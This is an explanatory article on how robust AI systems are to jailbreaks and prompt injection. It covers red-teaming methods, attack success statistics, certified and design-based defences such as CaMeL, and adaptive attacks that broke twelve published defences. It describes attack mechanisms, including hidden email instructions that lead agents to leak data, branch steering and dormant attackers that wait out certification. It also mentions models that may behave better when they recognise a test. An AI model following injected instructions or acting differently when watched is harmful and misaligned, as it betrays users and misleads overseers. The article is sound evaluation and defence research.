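# Continuous red-teaming and one-off adaptive evaluation sets as evidence of AI robustness

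## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

Robustness, in AI security, is the ability of an AI system to keep to its rules while somebody tries to make it break them. Developers measure it by attacking their own systems or paying others to do so, which is called red-teaming. Some of this testing uses a set of attacks collected once, and some continues for as long as the system is in use. Developers publish the results mostly in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a model at release. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such results as the main empirical basis for oversight.

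A robustness claim is a statement that a named system resists a named class of attackers to a stated degree. A recent example comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 the company tested the model as a browser agent, which carries out tasks on web pages by itself, using pages that contained hostile instructions. The test covered 110 scenarios with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded with the company's strongest protections on, but 29 of the 1,100 attempts, spread over 10 scenarios, succeeded with them off.

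A reader may conclude that this model, with these protections, withstood these 1,100 attempts. This is useful evidence because the 29 successes show that at least some of the attacks could work and that the protections stopped them. But the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is little evidence of how Fable 5.1 would hold up against an attacker who set out to beat it. People draw very different lessons from zeros like this one. After Claude Opus 5 got a similar score over 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder ran a news story titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discussed 6,000 failed attempts on an AI assistant, but advised against deploying such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

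### Attacks, safeguards and threat models

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model gives help its rules forbid. Testers call a jailbreak universal when the same method works across most forbidden requests in a domain, such as biological weapons.

In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding an instruction in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to summarize their inbox, and hidden text in one email gets the agent to send out the last month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a particular victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking.

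A model may resist an attack because of its training or because of safeguards, which are protections the developer puts around it. In the browser test, one safeguard inspected incoming material for injected instructions, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) blocked actions that looked dangerous. A robustness claim can therefore be about the model alone or the model with its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with Fable carrying extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so a jailbreak result for Fable in those fields doesn't carry over to Mythos.

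Safeguards can also change which model answers. When certain classifiers flag a request, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model. In one coding test of Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, so the published "Fable 5.1" score is largely a score for Opus 4.8.

The other half of a robustness claim is the threat model, which sets out the assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, number of attempts and budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute how any change to the input affects the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see the output, either with the probabilities the model assigned to it or, at the lowest level, as text alone.

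Threat models can differ within a single document. In its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic let an automated attacker optimise directly against the test scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, where attackers don't know the exact deployment and risk detection with each attempt. The browser test assumed a much weaker attacker, with ten attempts and attacks built for another model, so its result of zero doesn't measure the same thing as the higher figures from the coding test.

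### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. Testers count it per attempt or per scenario, where a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt on it worked. Suppose that testers run 10 scenarios against three systems, with 20 attempts at each scenario and so 200 attempts per system:

| System | Successful attempts | Where they fall | ASR per attempt | ASR per scenario |
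|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | All in one scenario | 5% | 10% |
| B | 10 | One in each scenario | 5% | 100% |
| C | 20 | All in one scenario | 10% | 10% |

A and B have the same attack success rate per attempt, but an attacker who keeps retrying breaks B in every scenario and A in only one. Per attempt, attacks on C succeed twice as often as attacks on B, but with retries they break only a tenth as many scenarios. Which system is safer depends on whether attackers can retry and on what a break in A's one weak scenario would expose, and neither percentage includes that information.

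Real results diverge just as much depending on whether you count attempts or scenarios. In the computer-use test of Fable 5.1, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they were in different scenarios, so 2 of the 14 scenarios had a success (14%). Both figures are correct, and a press release could report either.

The per-scenario rate also rises with the number of attempts, so it means little without that number. An attack with an independent 5% chance of success on each try has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. VentureBeat reported that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's graphical interface without safeguards, rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. In tests that CAISI's *Technical Blog* described and Weights & Biases summarised, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

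A person or program also has to decide what counts as a success. This was fairly easy for the browser test, because software could check whether the agent had carried out the injected instruction. Jailbreaks are harder, because the judge must decide whether a long and perhaps evasive answer gave forbidden help. The automated judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as violations. Such a judge would miss a single real success about one time in six, which makes a report of zero successes less reassuring. Flagging safe responses inflates the ASR by counting failed attacks as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of judge can materially change a study's conclusions.

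An attack success rate (ASR) always depends on more than the model. Kaur lists the other factors: the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way testers sample. Changing any of these changes the ASR, even when the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published ASR comparisons fail for this reason, because they compare unlike quantities or rely on measurements of low validity.

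### Three claims that sound alike

"No attack succeeded" can suggest that the system rarely fails, that nobody can break it, or that breaking it takes a lot of resources. People confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

The claim that the system rarely fails is about an average over some distribution of inputs. A fixed set of scenarios can support the claim if the scenarios resemble those inputs. For the browser result, the distribution is a collection of 110 scenarios, which Anthropic selected so that the agent would always encounter the attack. Each scenario was attempted ten times, but the 1,100 attempts still cover only 110 different scenarios. The size of the set also matters. Kaur shows that a result with no failures is weaker evidence the rarer the failure in question. Attackers also don't sample inputs at random. If one input in ten million gets through, ordinary users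 may never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

The claim that no working attack exists is far stronger. Testing can refute it with one successful attack but can't prove it, however many attacks fail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) says that red-teaming in general can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. For prompt injection, the claim is probably false as well as unprovable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) holds that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Both can be true, because attacks can succeed less often even though a working one still exists.

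The claim about expense is that an attack exists, but finding it takes more time, skill or money than the attacker has. Much of computer security rests on claims of this kind. Nasr and colleagues point out that many real mechanisms are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They also warn against taking the comparison too far, since a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) can break in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographer's sense, however tedious the attack.

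Evidence for a claim about how much effort or money an attack takes has to include how many hours, queries or dollars the attackers spent, how skilled they were and, if they succeeded, at what point. The browser test has no such figures for Fable 5.1 because nobody in it was searching for new attacks on that model. Later that month, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The weight of that finding also depends on who searched, for how long and with what access. The effort required can also fall sharply after an attack is published, since other people can then reuse an attack that took an expert months to find.

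### The range of tests

Tests differ mainly in how much the attacker can learn about the system and whether that learning ever stops.

With a static set, testers run the same list of attacks against every system, without adapting them to its responses. This takes few resources, is repeatable, and is a reasonable way to check that previously fixed vulnerabilities remain fixed. However, the attacks are not tailored to the defence being tested, and a developer may have trained against them or close variants. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

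In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence by trying something, looking at what the system did, revising the attempt and trying again. A person can do this by hand, or a program can do it. Nasr and colleagues describe automated versions that use reinforcement learning (training by reward) or an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the mutations.

Testers often want to combine the strength of adaptive attacks with the convenience of a list, so they create a one-off adaptive evaluation set. They use an adaptive process for a limited period to produce scenarios and attacks, which they then score once or reuse. The browser set is one example. Another is a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which took the attacks submitted in its public competitions, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that transferred well between models.

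An adaptive evaluation set becomes static once its makers reuse it unchanged on a new model, because its attacks were adapted to the earlier model's defences. How much this matters depends on which model the attackers were working against. Gray Swan re-ran 2,679 successful attacks from one competition against all 13 models in it. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had broken weaker models barely transferred to stronger ones. A set built against last year's model will therefore tend to make this year's model look more robust than it is.

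Adding scenarios and attacks to a benchmark can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to figures reproduced by Schneier on Security. Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model in September, in a report that included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The testing conditions had also changed somewhat, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

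Some tests fall in between. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without the prompt-injection safeguards. A second version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, reached 56.87% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a picture of real threats, but its higher success rate shows that the first figure was not an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

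In live red-teaming for a fixed period, people or programs attack the actual system, as in a competition or a contract with outside experts. The attackers can adapt to this system, not just to its predecessors, and testers can record the resources attackers use, so the exercise can begin to support a claim about how much an attack requires. The results still cover only those attackers, with that access, during that period. CSET calls red-teaming results a snapshot and notes that the model, its protections and the make-up of the red team can all change afterwards, so tracking robustness requires repeating the exercise regularly.

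Continuous red-teaming is an ongoing programme that looks for new attacks, fixes what it finds and tests again, before and after release. Unlike in a long competition, the system changes in response to findings, so a finding from March may concern a version that no longer exists in June. The programme can produce evidence of how often new attacks turn up, how serious they are and how quickly the developer fixes them, which a single exercise can't. Like a single exercise, it can't prove that no attack is left.

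### The problem before language models

The practice of assuming a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Security researchers still assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a defence doesn't pass a test just because the attacker didn't know how it worked.

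Papers from 2013 and 2014 described adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, that an attacker modifies so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers then proposed defences, many of them at leading conferences, and other researchers kept breaking them. Nasr and colleagues trace this pattern through papers by Carlini and Wagner (2017), Athalye and colleagues (2018), Tramèr and colleagues (2020), and Croce and colleagues (2020). Breaking the defences generally took only variants of simple, known attacks. The defences had seemed robust because they had been tested against weak or fixed attacks, which are easy to survive.

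Attacks on image classifiers are easier to automate than attacks on language models. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an algorithm can calculate which small changes push the classifier towards a mistake, and a researcher can write code to suit the defence and let it run. Text changes in discrete steps, and the effect of changing a word is hard to predict. One well-known automated attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Expert humans routinely do better by creative trial and error, but they are expensive and their skill varies.

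Because strong attacks now take a lot of time or resources, many researchers who proposed defences for language models tested them on lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or on generic automated attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the adaptive testing of a decade earlier. In 2025 they broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

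## Statistical theory of a test with no failures

Even when the attacks are strong, a null result (a test in which no attack succeeds) can come from a robust system or from a test too small to detect a weak one. The required test size depends on the failure rate the testers want to rule out.

### The chance of a clean result

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all the prompts testers might draw, and they draw n of them independently. The system passes each prompt with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. Kaur works through the case of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. A system that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing all 520. If that failure rate is unacceptable, the most likely outcome of the test is false certification, meaning that a bad system passes because the test happened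 to draw no prompt on which it fails.

The table gives Kaur's calculations of the probability of false certification for tests of different sizes, and the number of prompts that would bring that probability below 5%.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts for under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
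| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

A test has to be ten times larger to detect a failure that is ten times rarer. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for a failure rate of one in a hundred but too few for one in a thousand.

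The same formula gives an upper bound on p. Testers solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for 520 prompts is 0.57%, or one in 174. This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that works for any number of failures. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983 to help doctors interpret studies in which nothing had gone wrong.

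The bound means that if p were above 0.57%, a test of this size would show no failures less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. At 0.57%, a million requests like those in the test would still produce about 5,700 failures. The bound also assumes that the judge caught every failure. If it missed one among the 520, the correct bound was about 0.9%.

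### How far a clean result should move a belief

To judge how much a test result should change their mind, a reader needs two hypotheses to compare. Kaur compares a system that fails at rate p with one that fails half as often, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For n trials with no failures, it is ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n, and the reader multiplies their prior odds in favor of the first hypothesis by this number.

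Suppose a reader thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely and then sees a test of 520 prompts with no failures. If the worse rate is one in a hundred, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the reader's probability for the worse system should drop from 50% to about 7%. If the worse rate is one in a thousand, the same prompts, effort and result give a ratio of 0.77, and the probability only drops to 44%.

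Kaur derives two theorems from this. Let N be the largest number of independent trials that a developer can run, τ the likelihood ratio that a clean result must reach, and r the better failure rate divided by the worse (one half, in these examples). The boundary between failures that such testing can and cannot address is a rate of about ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)). If failures are more common than this, a test of N trials or fewer is large enough, and the developer can calculate its size beforehand. If they are rarer, no test the developer can run is large enough, however varied its prompts. With 100,000 trials and the modest requirement that a clean result halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts.

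The stakes determine how small τ should be. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is one in a hundred, 9,204 if it is one in a thousand and 92,097 if it is one in ten thousand.

The first theorem supports ordinary benchmarks, and Kaur thinks that their critics have neglected it. If the worse of two systems fails on one prompt in a hundred, it should fail about five times on AdvBench's 520 prompts, and the better system two or three times. A run with no failures then multiplies the odds in favour of the better system by about 14. A run with one failure also favours the better system, but less strongly. When the worse system's failure rate is below about 1.3 in a thousand, one failure on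 a 520-prompt test is stronger evidence for the worse system than no failures would be for the better one.

Showing that a new model is safer than its predecessor takes more prompts than showing that its failure rate is low. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A benchmark can be large enough to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time but much too small to show that it fails half as often as its predecessor.

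The second theorem is solid, but it depends on several choices, including the comparison with a system that fails half as often. If the alternative were a system that never failed, the test could be about half the size, which would move the boundary without changing the overall conclusion. The scoring rule matters more. A stricter judge, who counts partial help as a failure, raises p and may lift a harm above the boundary, but the developer would then need some reason to think that the rates of partial and dangerous failures are correlated. Kaur also doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of the underlying rates.

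Kaur says the boundary would move if someone discovered a way of testing for rare failures in which the number of trials grows more slowly than 1/p. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, achieved large reductions of this sort on school mathematics problems. They generated the problems from templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures clustered around particular values. In one template, 82% of the errors made by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their algorithm draws some problems, identifies the values the failures have in common and draws those values more often. It then gives the over-sampled problems less weight to keep the estimate of the overall failure rate unbiased. In the best case this took 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling, though the other gains ranged from nothing to about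 17-fold.

This doesn't help when a test finds no failures. The algorithm requires the probability of each input, which is easy to calculate for a template and impossible to calculate for the prompts that attackers will write. It also uses the failures already found to guide its sampling, so if a round produces none, sampling continues exactly as before.

### What counts as one trial

The formulas above assume independent trials, but prompts in a real test rarely are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the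 upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the clusters statistically when the correlation is strong.

Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 was clustered in this way because it made ten attempts in each scenario. With the protections off, the 29 successes fell in 10 different scenarios, but if they had been independent, they would have fallen in about 26. With the protections on, no attempt succeeded. Treating the 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.27% on the success rate per attempt. It is safer to count the 110 scenarios and conclude that an attack might succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.7% of such scenarios.

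*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested an AI agent on 47 combinations of a task and an attack that could plausibly have worked, running each one three times with each of three models. With two of the models, all 141 attacks failed. The paper cautiously calculated its interval from the 47 combinations, which put the agent's resistance at between 92.4% and 100%. Using all 141 runs would have raised the lower limit to 97.3%.

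Adaptive testing needs a different unit of counting. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred probes, each adjusted to the last reply. If the expert's approach is wrong for the system, all hundred probes will fail together. A second trial requires a different operator who starts again and knows nothing of the first attempt. Samples counted this way are tiny. After three independent campaigns have failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 63%. After ten failed campaigns, it is 26%.

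A red-teaming campaign that fails to break a system can still be strong evidence that the system is safe, if it would probably have broken an unsafe one. Kaur writes q1 for the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system and q0 for the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). With illustrative values of 90% for q1 and 10% for q0, a failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark testing for a failure rate of one in a thousand would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds that far.

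Suppose instead that the campaign breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time, perhaps because the judge counts harmless answers as successes. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is as high as before, but a failed campaign now divides the odds that the system is unsafe by only 1.5. If the two rates were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. A developer who reports only that its red team usually succeeds therefore hasn't given readers enough to interpret a failure, because they also need to know how often the team succeeds against acceptable systems.

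To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, a system they know is vulnerable, which the red team attacks in the same way as the real target. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often the red team broke them. The control can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use, because the red team will then look better at finding the model's faults than it is. Estimating q0 is harder, because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

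### From the test to an attacker

Even a perfectly sampled test bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input that the testers sampled. Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical system whose failures all lie in a region of inputs that the test almost never reaches but people constantly reach in deployment. The test finds no failures, and the bound is correct for the test's own prompts, but the system fails constantly in use. To rule this out, the developer needs a linking assumption, some reason to believe that a low failure rate in the test implies a low one in deployment.

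Kaur's measurements give some reason to doubt this. Prompts within the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks much more closely. Researchers can't check this because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

An attacker deliberately undermines the linking assumption by searching for inputs that make the system fail. The clustering of failures that lets Kim and colleagues estimate a failure rate efficiently would also make this search easier.

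*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studies an attacker who does nothing until the evaluator has certified the system. During the test, the system behaves exactly as it would without an attacker, so no statistical method can detect the difference, and the certificate is valid for the period it covers. Suppose the system then runs H unchecked tasks, attacks succeed with probability v, and the system otherwise fails at rate p. Each certified system then has H(v − p) extra failures on average. For example, if v = 0.5 and p = 0, 1,000 unchecked tasks lead to 500 extra failures on average. A stricter test reduces that number only if it also rejects sound systems.

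Singh tried this in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, with a set of banking tasks. All 48 assessments ended in a certificate. In the tasks that followed, the agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 cases under attack and in none of 191 without attacks. The attacker doesn't need to be told that the test is over. In another experiment, a language model playing the attacker received only an unreliable signal of whether the assessment was still running. On average, it estimated the probability that the certificate had already been issued at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. Outside attackers who inject prompts are in a similar position even if they don't plan it, since they usually take no part in the developer's test.

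Singh's remedy is to keep counting failures after release and shut the system down permanently if there are more than the evaluator's assumed failure rate can plausibly explain. The excess failures then grow roughly with the square root of the number of tasks instead of in proportion to it. In live runs of 24 tasks, this monitor cut violations from 12 to 3.8 on average, even though the attacker could see its rule and its current reading. Much of the gain came from running only about half of the tasks. Among the tasks that ran, the share with a violation fell from 50% to about 31%. The method also needs a trustworthy record of failures and reacts only after some have happened, so it is a poor defence where a single failure would be a disaster.

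Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, which is also the probability that a test of k prompts finds no failures. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^k. A clean test of 520 prompts does not rule out a failure rate of 0.57%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 520 attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

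The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. Real attempts can be far from meeting these assumptions. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If both assumptions had held, it would have reached 78.6% within ten attempts. Evidently some scenarios broke easily and others hardly ever, so most of the later attempts went into the harder ones. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a similar pattern. With three answers sampled per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure, while several prompts failed all three times.

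If scenarios differ in difficulty, the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating the same attempt. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the formula can greatly underestimate the risk, because q rises over successive attempts.Plugging a measured one-attempt rate into the formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk.

### Proofs over a set of inputs

Certification in the strict sense needs an argument that covers untested inputs. Such arguments exist for image classifiers. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines a certified robustness claim in terms of one image and a maximum size of alteration, called the radius. The claim is that the classifier gives the same answer for every altered version of the image within that radius, so one counterexample refutes it.

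An ordinary robustness score is an average that already allows for failures, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. The average can also hide how bad the weakest cases are. Jung and Szyller mislabelled some images close to the line between two categories and planted them in a classifier's training data. A standard attack succeeded 37% of the time on ordinary images, while an attack of the same maximum size succeeded 91% of the time on the planted ones. Yet the classifier's ordinary robustness score hardly changed with the planted images present. The 91% is not an estimate of everyday risk, because the auditors created these weak spots themselves.

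Interval bound propagation can prove a certified claim by tracking the range of values that the altered images could produce at each layer of the network, and checking that the right category scores highest across that range. Randomised smoothing, another method, classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and chooses the category that the majority receive. A slight change to the image hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so if the majority is large enough, no change within a certain radius can overturn it. The method estimates the majority from a sample, so its certificate holds only with high probability.

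A certificate covers only changes that are within its radius and of the kind it measures. One that measures changes pixel by pixel is little help when somebody rotates the picture. Each image also needs its own certificate.

These gaps are much wider for language models. An attacker can rewrite the whole request, and two requests with the same meaning may share no words. A proof covering every prompt within a few edits of a known attack would provide a mathematical guarantee, but almost every new jailbreak would fall outside it.

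### Guarantees from the design of a system

Another approach to prompt injection is to accept that the model may be fooled and restrict what can happen when it is. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed the best-known version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a pattern Simon Willison had described, with two language models in separate roles. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing the emails or web pages involved. A quarantined model reads that material and returns values, such as a name or a summary, but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call.

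Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, and the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox. The quarantined model may well follow this instruction, but the program has no step that forwards an inbox, and the text in the notes can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text may influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't create a new one. The property doesn't rest on a sample of attacks, so (1 − p)^n doesn't apply to it.

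It assumes the user can be trusted, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks. It also doesn't ensure that the contents of a permitted step are true. An attacker who can't make the agent send an extra email may still be able to corrupt the summary in the email the user asked for.

This second gap grows when an agent works by looking at a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to such agents by having the privileged model write a plan with many branches for whatever might appear. An attacker can't add actions to the plan, but can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks on it while following a legitimate branch. The researchers call this branch steering. CaMeL's policies are of little use here because they can sensibly restrict an action like "send email", but a click at certain coordinates might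 do anything.

Garby and colleagues found that the part of CaMeL that tracks information can leak. For example, a program may skip a step because of a secret, and skipping it reveals something about the secret without the tracker detecting it. CaMeL's developers had not proved a theorem ruling out such leaks, and had called formal proof a crucial direction for future work. Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for agents and proved, with a computer checking each step, that secret data can't affect public outputs (setting aside what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes).

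In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded against their agent in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the agent was allowed to mark untrusted information as trusted where a task required it, and no record of where information came from can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their own evaluation and placed it outside their threat model.

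A guarantee for each agent also doesn't extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent reads a database and a coordinating agent passes the result to a third, which sends messages. The third agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instruction, including an attacker's text from the database. The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel. On their benchmark of 949 attacked tasks for each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the extended version.

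One of the five models, GPT-5.5, had an attack success rate of zero even without CaMeL. It also scored zero with the extended version of CaMeL, and each result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4%. However, the extended version also comes with a proof about attacks outside the benchmark, which holds if the software implements it correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero without protection may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

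The proof covers the design as specified and doesn't extend to systems that borrow its idea. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, included a simplified control that applied CaMeL's principle to shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. The control left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. The paper restricts this conclusion to its own adaptation, which replaced neither the agent's main loop nor the model that reads untrusted text.

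The main drawback of these designs is that the agent completes less useful work. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 in 48 runs without attacks. It completed 32 with its policies switched off and 18 with them on, while their own agent completed 36 with its protections always active. The loss is greater on tasks that nobody can plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks for *AgentDyn* in which the agent has to change its plan according to what it finds. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent didn't complete a single task with any of the four main models they tested, all of them now old. For computer use, Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

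Better models seem to lose less performance when CaMeL is added. On a set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version lowered the success rate of those two by less than one additional point.

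## Experiments that attack the same defence in fixed and adaptive ways

Most defences have no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them is a record of failed attacks. Researchers can check how strong that evidence is by attacking the same defence with both a fixed set of attacks and adaptive ones.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in October 2025, on 12 defences of four types:

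- Three defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective string.
- Three others (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) retrain the model.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that inspect the text going in or out.
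- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the promising ones and updates its approach. In the reinforcement learning version, a language model makes an attempt, receives the reply and a score, and revises the attempt, for five rounds. It runs 32 separate sessions per target, and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the paper describing each defence. In the search version, a language model writes eight new variants at a time from a pool of earlier attempts, and a second model marks the results out of ten. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

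The table compares this search with AgentDojo's single built-in attack template on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It gives attack success rates per scenario for two models, each with one defence added.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
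| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The Protect AI figures leave out some scenarios in which the filter mistook the data the attacker wanted for an attack and deleted it.

No attack in the static test succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Anyone who added a defence and ran the same test would have reported zero successful attacks, but the defence would not have caused that result.

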